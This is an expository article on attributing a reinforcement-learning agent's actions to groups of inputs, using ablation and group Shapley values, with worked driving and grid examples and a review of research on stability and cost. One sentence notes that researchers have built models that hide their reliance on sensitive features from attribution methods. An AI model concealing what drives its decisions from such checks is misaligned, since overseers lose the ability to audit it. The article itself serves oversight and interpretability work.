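# Attributing an agent's behavior to meaningful groups of its inputs

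## What it means to attribute an agent's action to a group of inputs

Input attribution is a family of methods for explaining what a trained AI system did on a particular occasion. Each part of the system's input gets an attribution score, which estimates how much that part contributed to the output. Most of these methods score very small parts, such as single pixels, sensor readings or words. Group-level attribution scores the parts that people recognise, such as a pedestrian in a camera image or a web page that a software assistant has just opened. These scores matter most to the people responsible for an agent, who want to know whether it acted for acceptable reasons. Much of the mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it.

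### Observations, features and components

An agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and responds with an action, following a rule called its policy. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, define a policy as a function that maps each state of the environment to a probability for every available action. They assume that a state consists of numbers, such as the velocity of an autonomous vehicle. Each number is a feature, the smallest input the agent receives. In an image the features are pixels, and in text they are tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

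*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) presents a policy that steers a simulated car through city traffic. The policy receives a structured observation, in which numbers are already grouped by the thing they describe, and no image. Six numbers describe each nearby vehicle: its speed, two coordinates, its orientation, and the two side lengths of the box that encloses it. Six numbers also describe each of the next two segments of the planned route, and one more records whether the relevant traffic light is red or green. From these, the policy computes where the car should be at each of the next four time steps. Each number is a feature. A component is a part of the observation that people recognise as one thing, such as a vehicle, with its six features, or the traffic light, with only one.

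An attribution method does not identify the components on its own. The overseer, the person or body that reads the attribution, has to choose groups, which are sets of features that the method scores as one unit. A partition is a division of all the features into groups that do not overlap. Overseers usually want each group to match a component, which is easy to arrange with an observation like PlanT's, but it is harder to know whether the policy treats the component as one thing. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, found a case where it did not. They removed the cones from a simulated roadworks site, which consists of a warning sign with cones behind it. Their agent, a successor of PlanT, then failed to react to the obstacle, although the sign was still there. They concluded that the policy responds to the cones and ignores the sign. A single score for the whole site could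 correctly show that the roadworks mattered, but it would not show the overseer whether the sign or the cones did.

### Why score groups at all

People can take in only a few scores at once, though experiments support this somewhat indirectly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants guessed what price a simple statistical model would predict for an apartment. Participants saw a model with either two features or eight, with or without the weight it gave each feature, and the predictions were the same for everyone. People who saw two features with their weights guessed the predictions best. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst, which the researchers attributed to information overload. But the short display did not make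 people noticeably better at following the model when it was right, and in three of the four experiments, seeing the weights made them less likely to correct its large mistakes. Showing fewer numbers therefore makes a model easier to predict, but that is only part of what an overseer needs.

Long lists of scores can also mislead when many features carry overlapping information, because the credit for that information spreads over all of them and each one looks unimportant. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, give this as a reason to group features, and another is that grouping reduces computation.

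The Shapley value, the standard way of dividing credit, requires the agent's output for every subset of the features, and $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets. Jullum and colleagues put the practical limit for exact computation at one or two dozen features. A PlanT observation with ten nearby vehicles has 60 + 12 + 1 = 73 features, hence about $9 \times 10^{21}$ subsets. If each vehicle and each route segment counts as one component, the same scene has 13 components and 8,192 subsets. In an example from Jullum and colleagues, sorting 50 features into 5 groups cuts the work by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. Sampling some of the subsets also helps, but according to them the sample has to grow quickly with the number of features to keep the scores accurate.

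### The Shapley value of a single feature

To divide credit, one first needs a single number to divide. For a policy this might be the probability of braking, or a score for how hard to brake. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features. For any subset $S$ of $N$, let $v(S)$ be the agent's output when only the features in $S$ are present. Stand-in values, called the baseline, replace the rest. Then $v(N)$ is the output the agent really produced, and $v(\emptyset)$ is its output with every feature at baseline. Game theorists call $v$ the value function of the game and the features its players. (Reinforcement learning has an unrelated "value function", the reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards.)

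Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 for games among people. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For an agent, the procedure is to start with every feature at baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, in random order. Each time, one records how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. The average of that change over all $n!$ orders is the Shapley value of $i$:

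$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change from adding $i$ to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

Three properties of these scores do most of the work in what follows.

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole difference between the actual output and the baseline output, $\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
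- Symmetry: two features that always make the same difference get the same score. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
- Null player: a feature that never makes any difference gets zero. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i = 0$.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate symmetry with a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so each party, including the smallest, gets a Shapley value of 1/3. If we also require linearity, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of their separate scores, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets all the requirements.

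Authors often offer this uniqueness as the reason to trust Shapley scores. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) argues convincingly that it is a weak reason to trust them as explanations of models. The properties constrain how one divides $v$ but not the choice of $v$, and no rule of division can make up for a badly chosen $v$. The paper would insist only on efficiency, since that property ties the scores to the quantity the overseer asked about.

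$v$ is difficult to define because a policy normally receives a complete observation, so someone has to decide what it would do with part of one. Beechey and colleagues show why this choice matters with a vehicle at a junction, where a road sign gives a direction (right) and a distance (10 miles). One agent follows the direction if it is available and otherwise picks a side at random. Another turns right if it has either the direction or the distance, and otherwise picks at random. Both agents always turn right when they see the whole sign, which is 0.5 above the probability with no sign. For the first agent, the direction gets the full 0.5 and the distance gets 0. For the second, each gets 0.25. The scores differ, even though the action is the same, only because the agents would have acted differently with only part of the sign.

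Researchers fill in the missing features in different ways. Beechey and colleagues average the policy's action probabilities over the states that the agent tends to visit and that share the known feature values. Another method draws the missing values independently of the known ones. If a model outputs its first input and ignores its second, but the two are correlated, the first method can give the ignored input a non-zero score because it carries information about the other. Independent draws give it a score of exactly zero, but they feed the model combinations of inputs that may never occur. An overseer who wants to know which inputs the policy uses will probably prefer independent draws.

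### A driving agent with five features

A small artificial case makes the arithmetic visible. A driving agent computes a braking score from the distance $d$ to the car ahead, the closing speed $c$, the state of the traffic light $l$, and two fields, $a$ and $b$, from the vehicle's log. Measured above baseline, its braking score is

$$v(S) = 6\cdot[\,d, c, l \text{ all in } S\,] + 4\cdot[\,a \text{ in } S\,] - 4\cdot[\,b \text{ in } S\,]$$

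where each square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With nothing present the score is 0. With everything present it is 6 + 4 − 4 = 6.

The 6 points that need $d$, $c$ and $l$ together are an interaction: a part of $v$ that appears only when all the features of a set are present. Game theorists call its size the Harsanyi dividend of the set. For a set $T$, as Il Idrissi and colleagues give it, the dividend is

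$$I(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S)$$

which takes the output for the whole of $T$ and strips out everything that smaller subsets already account for. For $\{d, c, l\}$ every smaller subset has an output of 0, so the dividend is 6. For a single feature it is just that feature's own effect, 4 for $a$ and −4 for $b$. Every other set has a dividend of 0.

The Shapley value is quick to compute from the dividends because it splits each one equally among the members of its set: $\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} I(T)/|T|$. In this example, $d$, $c$ and $l$ each get a third of 6, and the log fields keep their own effects. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) uses the same identity to connect interactions in neural networks with Shapley scores.

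| Feature | Output with this feature alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ | 0 | 2 |
| Closing speed $c$ | 0 | 2 |
| Traffic light $l$ | 0 | 2 |
| Log field $a$ | 4 | 4 |
| Log field $b$ | −4 | −4 |
| Sum | 0 | 6 |

The long formula gives the same result. Adding $d$ raises the output by 6 if $c$ and $l$ are already present, and otherwise changes nothing. The preceding set can therefore be $\{c,l\}$, $\{c,l,a\}$, $\{c,l,b\}$ or $\{c,l,a,b\}$, with weights 1/30, 1/20, 1/20 and 1/5. These weights add up to 1/3, so $d$ is credited with a third of 6, which is 2. In a random order, $d$ earns the 6 points only when it comes after both $c$ and $l$, which happens a third of the time.

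The Shapley values are correct, but they don't show whether the inputs act jointly or independently. Another agent could independently add 2 points of braking for each of $d$, $c$ and $l$, treat the log fields as before, and get the same five values. But if the traffic light is set to baseline, that agent keeps 4 points of braking, while the agent in the example drops to 0.

### Faithfulness, and what a choice of groups does to it

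Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that is persuasive but wrong. Attribution scores are faithful to the degree that they match what drives the output. *Sum-of-Parts Models* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that uses a bone fragment to detect a fracture in an X-ray and ignores a jagged line nearby. A faithful attribution gives the fragment a positive score and the line zero, even if a doctor would look at both.

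Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation loses information by simplifying the model, so anyone who looks for a counterexample will nearly always find one. The degree of faithfulness is also not simple to measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

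Grouping inputs makes it easier to mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. Overseers choose groups that are familiar to them, so the group scores tend to look sensible whatever the policy is doing. One question is whether a group's score stays faithful when several features are treated as one. In the driving example, the car ahead supplies $d$ and $c$ and the light supplies $l$, so the 6-point interaction involves both components. The share credited to the car depends on the method, because a Shapley value computed with whole groups as the players need not equal the sum of the members' own scores.

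A choice of groups can also conceal effects. An overseer who groups $a$ and $b$ as "log" and adds their scores gets 4 − 4 = 0, although either field alone moves the braking score by 4 points. Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for grouping and that groups can disguise the contributions of single features, but they judge that with many features the benefits far outweigh this risk. That may well be right for the car-insurance predictions on which they tried the method, but it is harder to accept when the overseer wants to find out whether the log affects the braking at all.

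## Removing one component and measuring the change in behavior

The most direct way to find out whether an agent relies on a component is to take the component away and see what the agent does differently. This is component ablation. For a group of features $G$, the ablation score is

$$\Delta(G) = v(N) - v(N \setminus G)$$

which is the agent's output on the full observation minus its output when stand-in values replace the features in $G$. A positive score means that the component raised the output. The method is cheap. With one fixed set of stand-in values, the PlanT scene with 13 components takes 14 runs of the policy: one on the full observation and one without each component. Exact Shapley values over the same components would take 8,192.

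The overseer chooses an output to explain, chooses what will replace the component, runs the agent on the altered observation, and takes the difference between the two outputs. The last two steps are mechanical, so most errors come from the two choices. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, describe a family of methods in similar terms, where each method needs a rule for removing features and a rule for summarising the effect. Ablation has the simplest summary rule, which they call leave-one-out. The Shapley value instead averages over many removals.

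### Action, predicted return and achieved return

A component can matter to one of the agent's outputs and not to another. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) argue in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that earlier work overlooked this. Their framework is SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), and the 2025 theory paper by Beechey and colleagues extends it to three outputs. Behavior is the probability that the agent takes a given action, the outcome is the total reward it goes on to collect (the return), and the prediction is an estimate of that return that the agent or an observer might make. SVERL divides credit with Shapley values, but the same distinctions apply to a single ablation.

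At the junction described earlier, the left and right routes to the destination are equally long. Hiding the sign therefore leaves the car's expected return at 8, even though it makes the car less likely to turn right.

Predicted return can differ from both. One of the 2023 examples is a grid of four squares in two rows, with the goal to the north. Each move costs 1 point, reaching the goal earns 10, and north is the best move from every square, so the agent collects 8 points from the south row and 9 from the north row. When the row number is hidden from an agent in the south row, someone who knows only the column cannot tell which row the agent is in. The predicted return therefore rises from 8 to 8.5, which gives the row number an ablation score of −0.5 (its Shapley value is also −0.5). But the agent moves north whether or not it knows its row, and it still collects 8.

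Tic-tac-toe shows the opposite error. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is 0 in every position and no square gets any credit for the prediction. In one position that Beechey and colleagues examine, the agent loses unless it blocks the bottom-centre square. When they score the achieved return instead of the predicted return, the opponent's two threatening marks get the highest scores. An overseer who saw only the scores for predicted return might conclude that the agent pays no attention to the board. Several earlier studies computed Shapley scores for an agent's return estimates, and such scores are easy to mistake for explanations of behavior.

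Measuring the achieved return takes more work, because the agent has to act on the reduced observation while its reward is recorded. SVERL hides the features whenever the agent is in the state under study and shows them in every other state, so any loss comes from the decision made in that state. The 2023 paper also defines a global version, which hides the features in every state. This can change which components look important, because a pedestrian matters a lot to a self-driving car in a few states, while road markings matter a little in many.

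For most oversight questions about a single decision, behavior is the right output to measure. Achieved return is better for deciding whether an agent can safely do without a sensor. Predicted return is often the easiest of the three to compute, but it can't be used to answer either kind of question.

### Agents with many actions

If an agent has only two actions, the probability of one determines the probability of the other. With more actions, each component has a separate score for each action, and the score for the best action can be a misleading measure of the component's effect on the return. In another grid from the 2023 paper, the agent's column contributes more than its row to the probability of the best move. But both contribute equally to the achieved return, because knowing the column also makes the worst move more likely.

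Numbering the actions and explaining the average number would avoid the long list, but the average can be misleading when the actions are discrete. Suppose 0 means left, 1 means straight on and 2 means right. An agent that turns left half the time and right half the time has an average action of 1, which it never takes. Beechey and colleagues reject such averages for this reason and use action probabilities instead. For a continuous action, such as braking force, the average is meaningful and one can explain it directly.

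In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) extend an earlier Shapley-based method for two-action agents to the video games MsPacman, which has 9 actions, and RoadRunner, which has 18. They trained agents, recorded 1,000 episodes in each game, and used the agent's image encoder to turn the screen into 16 numbers. They scored those numbers with SHAP, a software package for estimating Shapley values. The paper gives one formula based on action probabilities, but also another that averages the actions themselves, without the warning about discrete actions.

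The scores are easiest to interpret in a third environment, LunarLander, where the agent observes eight physical quantities and has four actions. Vertical velocity had the largest average score under all three training algorithms, which makes sense for a landing task. The researchers acknowledge that the 16 numbers in the two video games have no human meaning, so an overseer cannot tell from a high score for number 13 whether the agent was responding to a ghost. One training algorithm produced game-playing agents that always took the same action, and their scores were negligible, as they should be.

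ReShap also trains simpler models to imitate the agents. In RoadRunner, decision trees earned 98.9% and 102.7% of the return of the two agents that varied their actions. Linear regression, which predicts the action's number and rounds it, earned almost none. In LunarLander, a tree chose the same action as one agent in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its return, while logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4%. So closely matching an agent's actions does not guarantee a similar return. Training these imitations does not use the attribution scores, so the high returns are not evidence that the scores are faithful. For attribution, ReShap mainly shows that such scores can be computed for agents with many actions.

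### What takes the component's place

Removing a component always means replacing it with something else, and the traffic light in the driving example shows how much the measured change depends on the replacement. Suppose the light is now red and the 6-point interaction requires a red light. Suppose also that the light is red in 30% of all recorded scenes, but in 90% of those that match the present scene in the other four features. Those four features keep their actual values, and the two log fields cancel.

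| What replaces the red light | Average braking score | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed value: green | 0 | 6 |
| The light from a random recorded scene | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| The light from a random matching scene | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| A fixed value: red | 6 | 0 |

Every row uses the same agent and scene, and every calculation is correct. The score of 6 compares the agent's braking with what it would do at a green light. The 4.2 compares the current light with a typical one, and the 0.6 measures what the light adds to what the surrounding traffic already implies. The last row changes nothing, so it would give 0 for any agent. All four count as "removing the light", so an ablation score means little unless the reader knows what replaced the component. Similarly, for a language-model agent, deleting a tool's result and replacing it with an error message are different ablations.

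A fixed baseline is the simplest choice, and anyone can repeat the calculation exactly, but hardly any value is neutral. A distance of zero, for instance, means that a car is touching the bumper. Beechey and colleagues point out that an agent has no reason to interpret a special value as "missing" unless it encountered that value in training.

Independent draws avoid relying on one arbitrary value by averaging over many recorded ones. If the overseer takes the whole group from a single recorded scene, its features are consistent with one another. For example, a car's distance stays paired with the closing speed recorded in the same scene. But the group may not be consistent with the rest of the observation. A car that was pulling away at a green light can end up in front of a red one. Editing a game image can likewise produce a frame that could never occur in play. The agent's response to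 such inputs may have little to do with its normal behavior.

The 2025 SVERL paper argues for conditional draws, which use only values that fit the features left in place. Its first reason is that an agent's response to an impossible state is uninterpretable. Its second is that the main advantage of independent draws, a score of exactly zero for an unused feature, rarely matters because neural networks use almost every input a little. The second reason is less convincing, since an overseer can learn just as much from a score close to zero. Conditional draws are also hard to compute because they require an estimate of how all the features vary together in the states the agent visits. In large environments, this means training a separate model.

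Shuffling works on a whole dataset instead of one decision. The analyst swaps a group's values among the recorded samples, keeps the model unchanged, and measures how much its average error rises. This method is called permutation importance, and *Grouped feature importance and combined features effect plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2022) defines a version for groups. To use it on an agent, the analyst must first define an error, such as a departure from the original action. Shuffling breaks the link between the group and everything else, so when features are correlated, it can test the model on combinations for which it had little or no data. Conditional versions avoid this, but they measure only what the group adds once all the other features are known. Au and colleagues leave them out of their comparison because the results mean something different.

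A more drastic option is to retrain the agent without the component. Au and colleagues explain that the result then describes the learning algorithm rather than the particular model. Retraining can show that a good driving agent does not need the log, but the original agent may still rely on it. In reinforcement learning, retraining may also fail to converge when the agent can see only part of the state.

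### When components are correlated

The choice of replacement matters most when inputs are correlated. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading, so $x_1 = x_2$, and a third input $x_3$ varies independently. All three inputs have mean 0. Model A outputs $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, and model B outputs $2x_1 + x_3$. The models give the same output on every input that can occur. The table shows the ablation scores when both sensors read 1.

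| Ablated | Model A, independent draws | Model B, independent draws | Either model, conditional draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second sensor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both sensors | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Independent draws correctly show that model B ignores the second sensor. With conditional draws, each sensor scores zero in both models because the other sensor reveals its reading. Someone who ablated the sensors one at a time this way would conclude that neither model uses either sensor.

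This is a simplified version of an example from Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*. They worked at Discover Financial Services, a US lender, and US lenders have to explain loan denials to applicants. If a lender retrains its model and the predictions barely change, it would be awkward for the explanations to change completely. The paper therefore examines when similar models are certain to have similar scores.

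With conditional draws they always do. Ablation is a special case of the formulas that the paper covers, and for two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ the result is

$$\lVert \Delta_{f_1}(G) - \Delta_{f_2}(G) \rVert \le \lVert f_1 - f_2 \rVert$$

where the double bars stand for the typical (root-mean-square) size over the data. The scores can never differ by more than the models' outputs do.

Independent draws do not guarantee this, as models A and B show. They can also produce scores far larger than the model's outputs. In another of the paper's examples, a model amplifies the difference between two nearly identical sensors. If the shared signal has a typical size of 1, the noise in each sensor is about 0.01 and the model outputs $10(x_1 - x_2)$, then the output is typically about 0.14, but independent draws give the sensors scores of about 10 with opposite signs.

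Miroshnikov and colleagues treat this as instability, which it is for a lender. For someone overseeing an agent, though, the large scores could be a useful warning, because the output would jump by about 10 if one sensor failed and started reporting its average value. Conditional draws would not reveal that danger.

Lin and colleagues reach a compatible result and add a cost on the other side. They consider a model with $n$ features whose output changes by at most $L$ times any change in its input and never exceeds $B$ in size. If the input changes from $x$ to $x'$, the whole list of ablation scores changes by at most

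$$2\sqrt{n}\,(L + 2BM)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

when one uses conditional draws. $M$ measures how quickly the likely values of the missing features shift as the known ones change. With a fixed baseline or independent draws the $2BM$ term disappears, so the guarantee is stronger. The same bounds hold for Shapley values.

If the model changes instead, the limit is $2\sqrt{n}$ times the largest gap between the old and new outputs. Conditional draws count only gaps on realistic inputs, while the alternatives also count gaps on inputs that the agent will never receive. Lin and colleagues note that other researchers have exploited this to build models that hide their reliance on sensitive features.

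Grouping tightens these limits for the list of scores as a whole, because the list is shorter, but the limit on any single score stays the same. Lin and colleagues use patches of pixels as features in their image experiments and state that the theory extends to groups. Each group's score still compares two outputs, so with $k$ groups the factor $2\sqrt{n}$ becomes $2\sqrt{k}$. For the PlanT scene, it falls from about 17 for 73 features to about 7 for 13 components. Lin and colleagues also describe their limits as conservative, and the conditional limit is infinite for perfectly correlated features.

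Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if groups are statistically independent of one another, conditional and independent draws give the same output for every combination of whole groups. In the table above, for example, every method gives the pair of sensors a score of 2. An overseer with independent groups therefore gets the stability of conditional draws without estimating how the features vary together.

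Independent groups, however, may not be the components people care about. Cars tend to slow down at red lights, so the car ahead and the traffic light are correlated. An overseer could merge them into one group and get a stable score, but couldn't tell from that score whether the agent was braking for the car or for the light. The paper groups inputs by their measured statistical dependence, which makes sense for hundreds of overlapping financial variables but is harder to justify for a handful of objects on a road.

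### Why ablation scores do not add up

Ablation scores don't always add up to the output, even with a fixed baseline and uncorrelated components. In the driving example, where removing the light means setting it to its green baseline, removing each of the three components gives the following results.

| Component | Braking score without it | Ablation score | Braking score with it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
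| Car ahead $\{d, c\}$ | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Traffic light $\{l\}$ | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Log $\{a, b\}$ | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 12 | 0 |

The agent's braking score is 6, but the ablation scores total 12. The car and the light each score 6, and both scores are correct because the agent would stop braking if it lost either one. However, they cannot both be shares of the same 6 points. The log's score of zero is also correct for the log as a whole, since the effects of $a$ and $b$ cancel.

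The dividends from the first section explain the total. The output is the sum of all the dividends, and removing a group destroys every interaction that has at least one member in it:

$$\Delta(G) = \sum_{T \cap G \neq \emptyset} I(T)$$

Ablation therefore counts each interaction once for every group that contains at least one of its features. The interaction among $d$, $c$ and $l$ involves two groups, so its 6 points are counted twice. If the overseer scored all five features separately, those points would be counted three times and the total would be 18.

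Redundancy causes the opposite error. Suppose a different agent has a radar, $p$, and a camera, $q$, and brakes with a score of 6 if either of them reports an obstacle. When both report one, removing either sensor leaves the other to trigger the brakes, so each ablation score is 0. Removing both lowers the score by 6. Each sensor has a dividend of 6, and the pair has a dividend of −6, which cancels the double counting when both are present. Removing one sensor removes its own 6 and the pair's −6, so the score doesn't change.

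The 2025 SVERL paper contains a case of this kind. At a second junction, the sign points left and gives a distance of 2 miles, and one of the agents can work out the correct turn from either one. Its expected return is 9 if it sees the direction, the distance or both, and 4 if it sees neither. Hiding one feature therefore doesn't change the expected return, but hiding the whole sign lowers it by 5. The familiar grouping helps here because the two redundant features belong to the same sign. It would not help with the radar and the camera if the overseer counted them as separate components.

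Removing a component can miss its contribution when another component can replace it. A partial remedy is to reverse the test by adding the component to a model that has none. Au and colleagues compare a group with a model that has no features, as well as with the full model, to see what the group contributes on its own. The radar alone gives 6 and so does the camera alone, which reveals the redundancy. The reverse test fails on the original driving agent, where every component alone gives 0 (last column of the table), because it misses effects that need several components together.

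A component can also be harmless only because another one is present. In one state of another grid in the 2023 SVERL paper, the agent's column is enough to determine the best move, so hiding the row changes nothing and the row's ablation score is 0. But an agent that knew only its row would be more likely to choose the wrong move than one that knew neither coordinate, so the row's Shapley value is negative. An overseer would want to know this before trusting the agent with an unreliable column sensor.

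Basing an explanation on one removal is also risky. The 2023 paper explained why a simulated taxi's east–west position mattered less to its performance than its north–south position, using a plausible case in which one coordinate was known and the other was not. The 2025 paper reports that the two scores had accidentally been swapped, and that the explanation covered only some of the combinations that a Shapley value averages over.

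The obvious way to find backups is to remove components together. The 13 components of the PlanT scene form 78 pairs, but removing a pair won't change the behavior if a third component can still produce it. Testing for that means removing sets of three, and there are another 286 of those.

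## Shapley values computed over groups

Ablation scores can count a shared effect twice, and they miss components that have a backup. A Shapley value avoids both problems by averaging a component's effect over every combination of other components that could already be present. The overseer gets one score per component by treating each group as a single player. Several teams proposed this at about the same time, and Jullum and colleagues called it groupShapley.

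### The formula and its properties

Suppose the overseer has divided the features into $k$ groups, $\mathcal{G} = \{G_1, \dots, G_k\}$. The group Shapley value of $G_i$ is

$$\phi_{G_i} = \sum_{T \subseteq \mathcal{G} \setminus \{G_i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(k-|T|-1)!}{k!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{G_i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

Here $T$ is a set of other groups, and $|T|$ is the number of groups in it, however many features they contain. $v(T)$ is the agent's output when every feature in those groups is present. The bracket is the change in output when all the features of $G_i$ are added together, and the fraction is again a share of orderings, this time of the $k$ groups. A group's Shapley value is therefore the average change it makes when whole groups are added in random order.

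This is an ordinary Shapley value whose players are groups, so efficiency, symmetry, the null-player property and linearity all hold for whole groups. The group scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Symmetry does not depend on group size, so a vehicle with six features has no built-in advantage over a traffic light with one. The log in the driving example is a null player, even though each of its two fields affects the braking. The choice of stand-in values matters as much as before, and Jullum and colleagues use conditional draws.

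### The driving example with three groups

Let the groups be the car ahead $\{d, c\}$, the traffic light $\{l\}$ and the log $\{a, b\}$. Three groups form eight coalitions, and calculating the car's Shapley value uses all eight.

| Groups already present | Weight | Output before the car arrives | Output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light | 1/6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Log | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
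| Light and log | 1/3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The car's score is 6 × (1/6 + 1/3) = 3. The light's calculation is the same with the two names swapped, so it also gets 3. The log never changes the output, because its two fields arrive together and cancel, and it gets 0. The scores add up to the braking score of 6. (The Shapley values of $d$ and $c$ add up to 4, so the group's score is not always the sum of its members' scores.)

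The ablation scores were 6, 6 and 0, for a total of 12. The Shapley values correct the total by splitting the interaction between the car and the light. However, the car's score is now 3, even though the agent would lose all 6 points of braking without the car. As with single features, agents can have the same scores even if they would respond very differently to a missing component. One example is the agent from the previous section with the redundant radar and camera.

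| Agent with two components | Output with one component alone | Ablation score of each | Group Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Needs either one | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Adds 3 points for each | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With two components, the Shapley value is the average of the other two columns. It credits both the radar and the camera but doesn't show that they are redundant, so an overseer worried about a sensor failing should also look at the ablation scores. An exact Shapley calculation already includes the output with each group missing, so these scores require no further runs of the agent.

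### Cost

For $n$ single features, each score is a sum of $2^{n-1}$ terms. For $k$ groups, it is a sum of $2^{k-1}$ terms, fewer by a factor of $2^{n-k}$. In the earlier example of 50 features in 5 groups, this factor is $2^{45}$, or about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$, and only 32 coalitions remain. The sizes of the groups don't affect the number of coalitions.

Evaluating each coalition can still take many runs of the policy. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the computation needed for exact scores as $2^n$ multiplied by the number of inputs averaged over to fill in the missing features. Grouping reduces only the first factor. For the 13 components of the PlanT scene, with 1,000 recorded scenes used to fill in missing components, the overseer would still have to run the policy about 8 million times.

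### Sampling when there are many groups

Grouping may also leave too many groups to calculate Shapley values exactly. Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*, give the example of 200 features in 30 groups, which still form more than a billion coalitions.

The usual solution is to average over a random sample of the orders. With a fixed baseline, an order of 30 groups takes 31 runs of the agent and gives one recorded change for every group. The changes within an order add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so the averages do too, even after a handful of orders.

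The individual scores need more orders to become accurate. In the driving example, the car's change is 6 if it arrives after the light and 0 otherwise. After $K$ random orders, the typical error in its score is $3/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.3 for 100 orders and 0.03 for 10,000. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at this rate for group scores in general if the changes have finite variance.

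They also reduce the computation needed for independent draws by pairing each sampled coalition with a single recorded observation. With $K$ sampled coalitions, the work is proportional to $K$, and the error still shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$. The obvious method, which averages each coalition over $K$ recorded observations, takes work proportional to $K^2$.

Better sampling can reduce the number of runs further. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe *shapr*, a software package that accepts groups as well as single features. It runs the model on a sample of coalitions and fits scores to the outputs by weighted regression, a method called KernelSHAP. Paired sampling adds the opposite of each sampled coalition, made up of everything that coalition left out. The equivalent for orders is to use each order with its reverse. In the driving example, the car comes after the light in one of the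 two orders, so every pair gives exactly 3. In experiments that the package's developers cite, paired sampling with corrected weights was as accurate as standard KernelSHAP with only 5% to 50% as many coalitions. The package can also estimate its own sampling error and keep adding coalitions until that error is small compared with the spread of the scores.

In *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, from later in 2021, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas used sampling to explain a model that predicts inflammatory bowel disease from gene activity. They sorted the 22,283 genes in the data into published sets of related genes. The model relied on genes from 23 of these sets, which form about 8.4 million coalitions, and the researchers sampled 5,000 of them. The model gave a non-zero weight to only 45 genes, but the 23 sets contained 4,834, because the researchers kept every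 gene in each set in case the genes were correlated. The scores therefore describe how informative each set is for the prediction. A reader who only wants to know which genes the model uses can look at the 45 weights.

### Exact scores for tree models

For a decision tree, one can compute exact scores without going through every coalition. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and ends at a leaf, which holds the output. *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021) computes the scores leaf by leaf, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the depth of the tree instead of the number of features.

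Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, remove the exponential cost altogether for scores against a fixed baseline. Take a leaf with output $r$. As groups switch from baseline to actual values, the tree reaches this leaf only when certain groups are on and certain others are off. Say that $p$ groups must be on and $q$ must be off. (If a group would have to be both, the tree never reaches the leaf and it contributes nothing.) Each group that must be on then gets

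$$\frac{(p-1)!\,q!}{(p+q)!}\,r$$

and each group that must be off gets

$$-\frac{p!\,(q-1)!}{(p+q)!}\,r$$

Adding these amounts over all the leaves gives the exact group Shapley values. A tree that reproduced the braking interaction would have a leaf with output 6 that is reached only when $d$, $c$ and $l$ all have their actual values. If the car is one group, $p = 2$ and $q = 0$, so the car and the light each get 3. If each feature is its own group, $p = 3$ and each feature gets 2, as in the first section.

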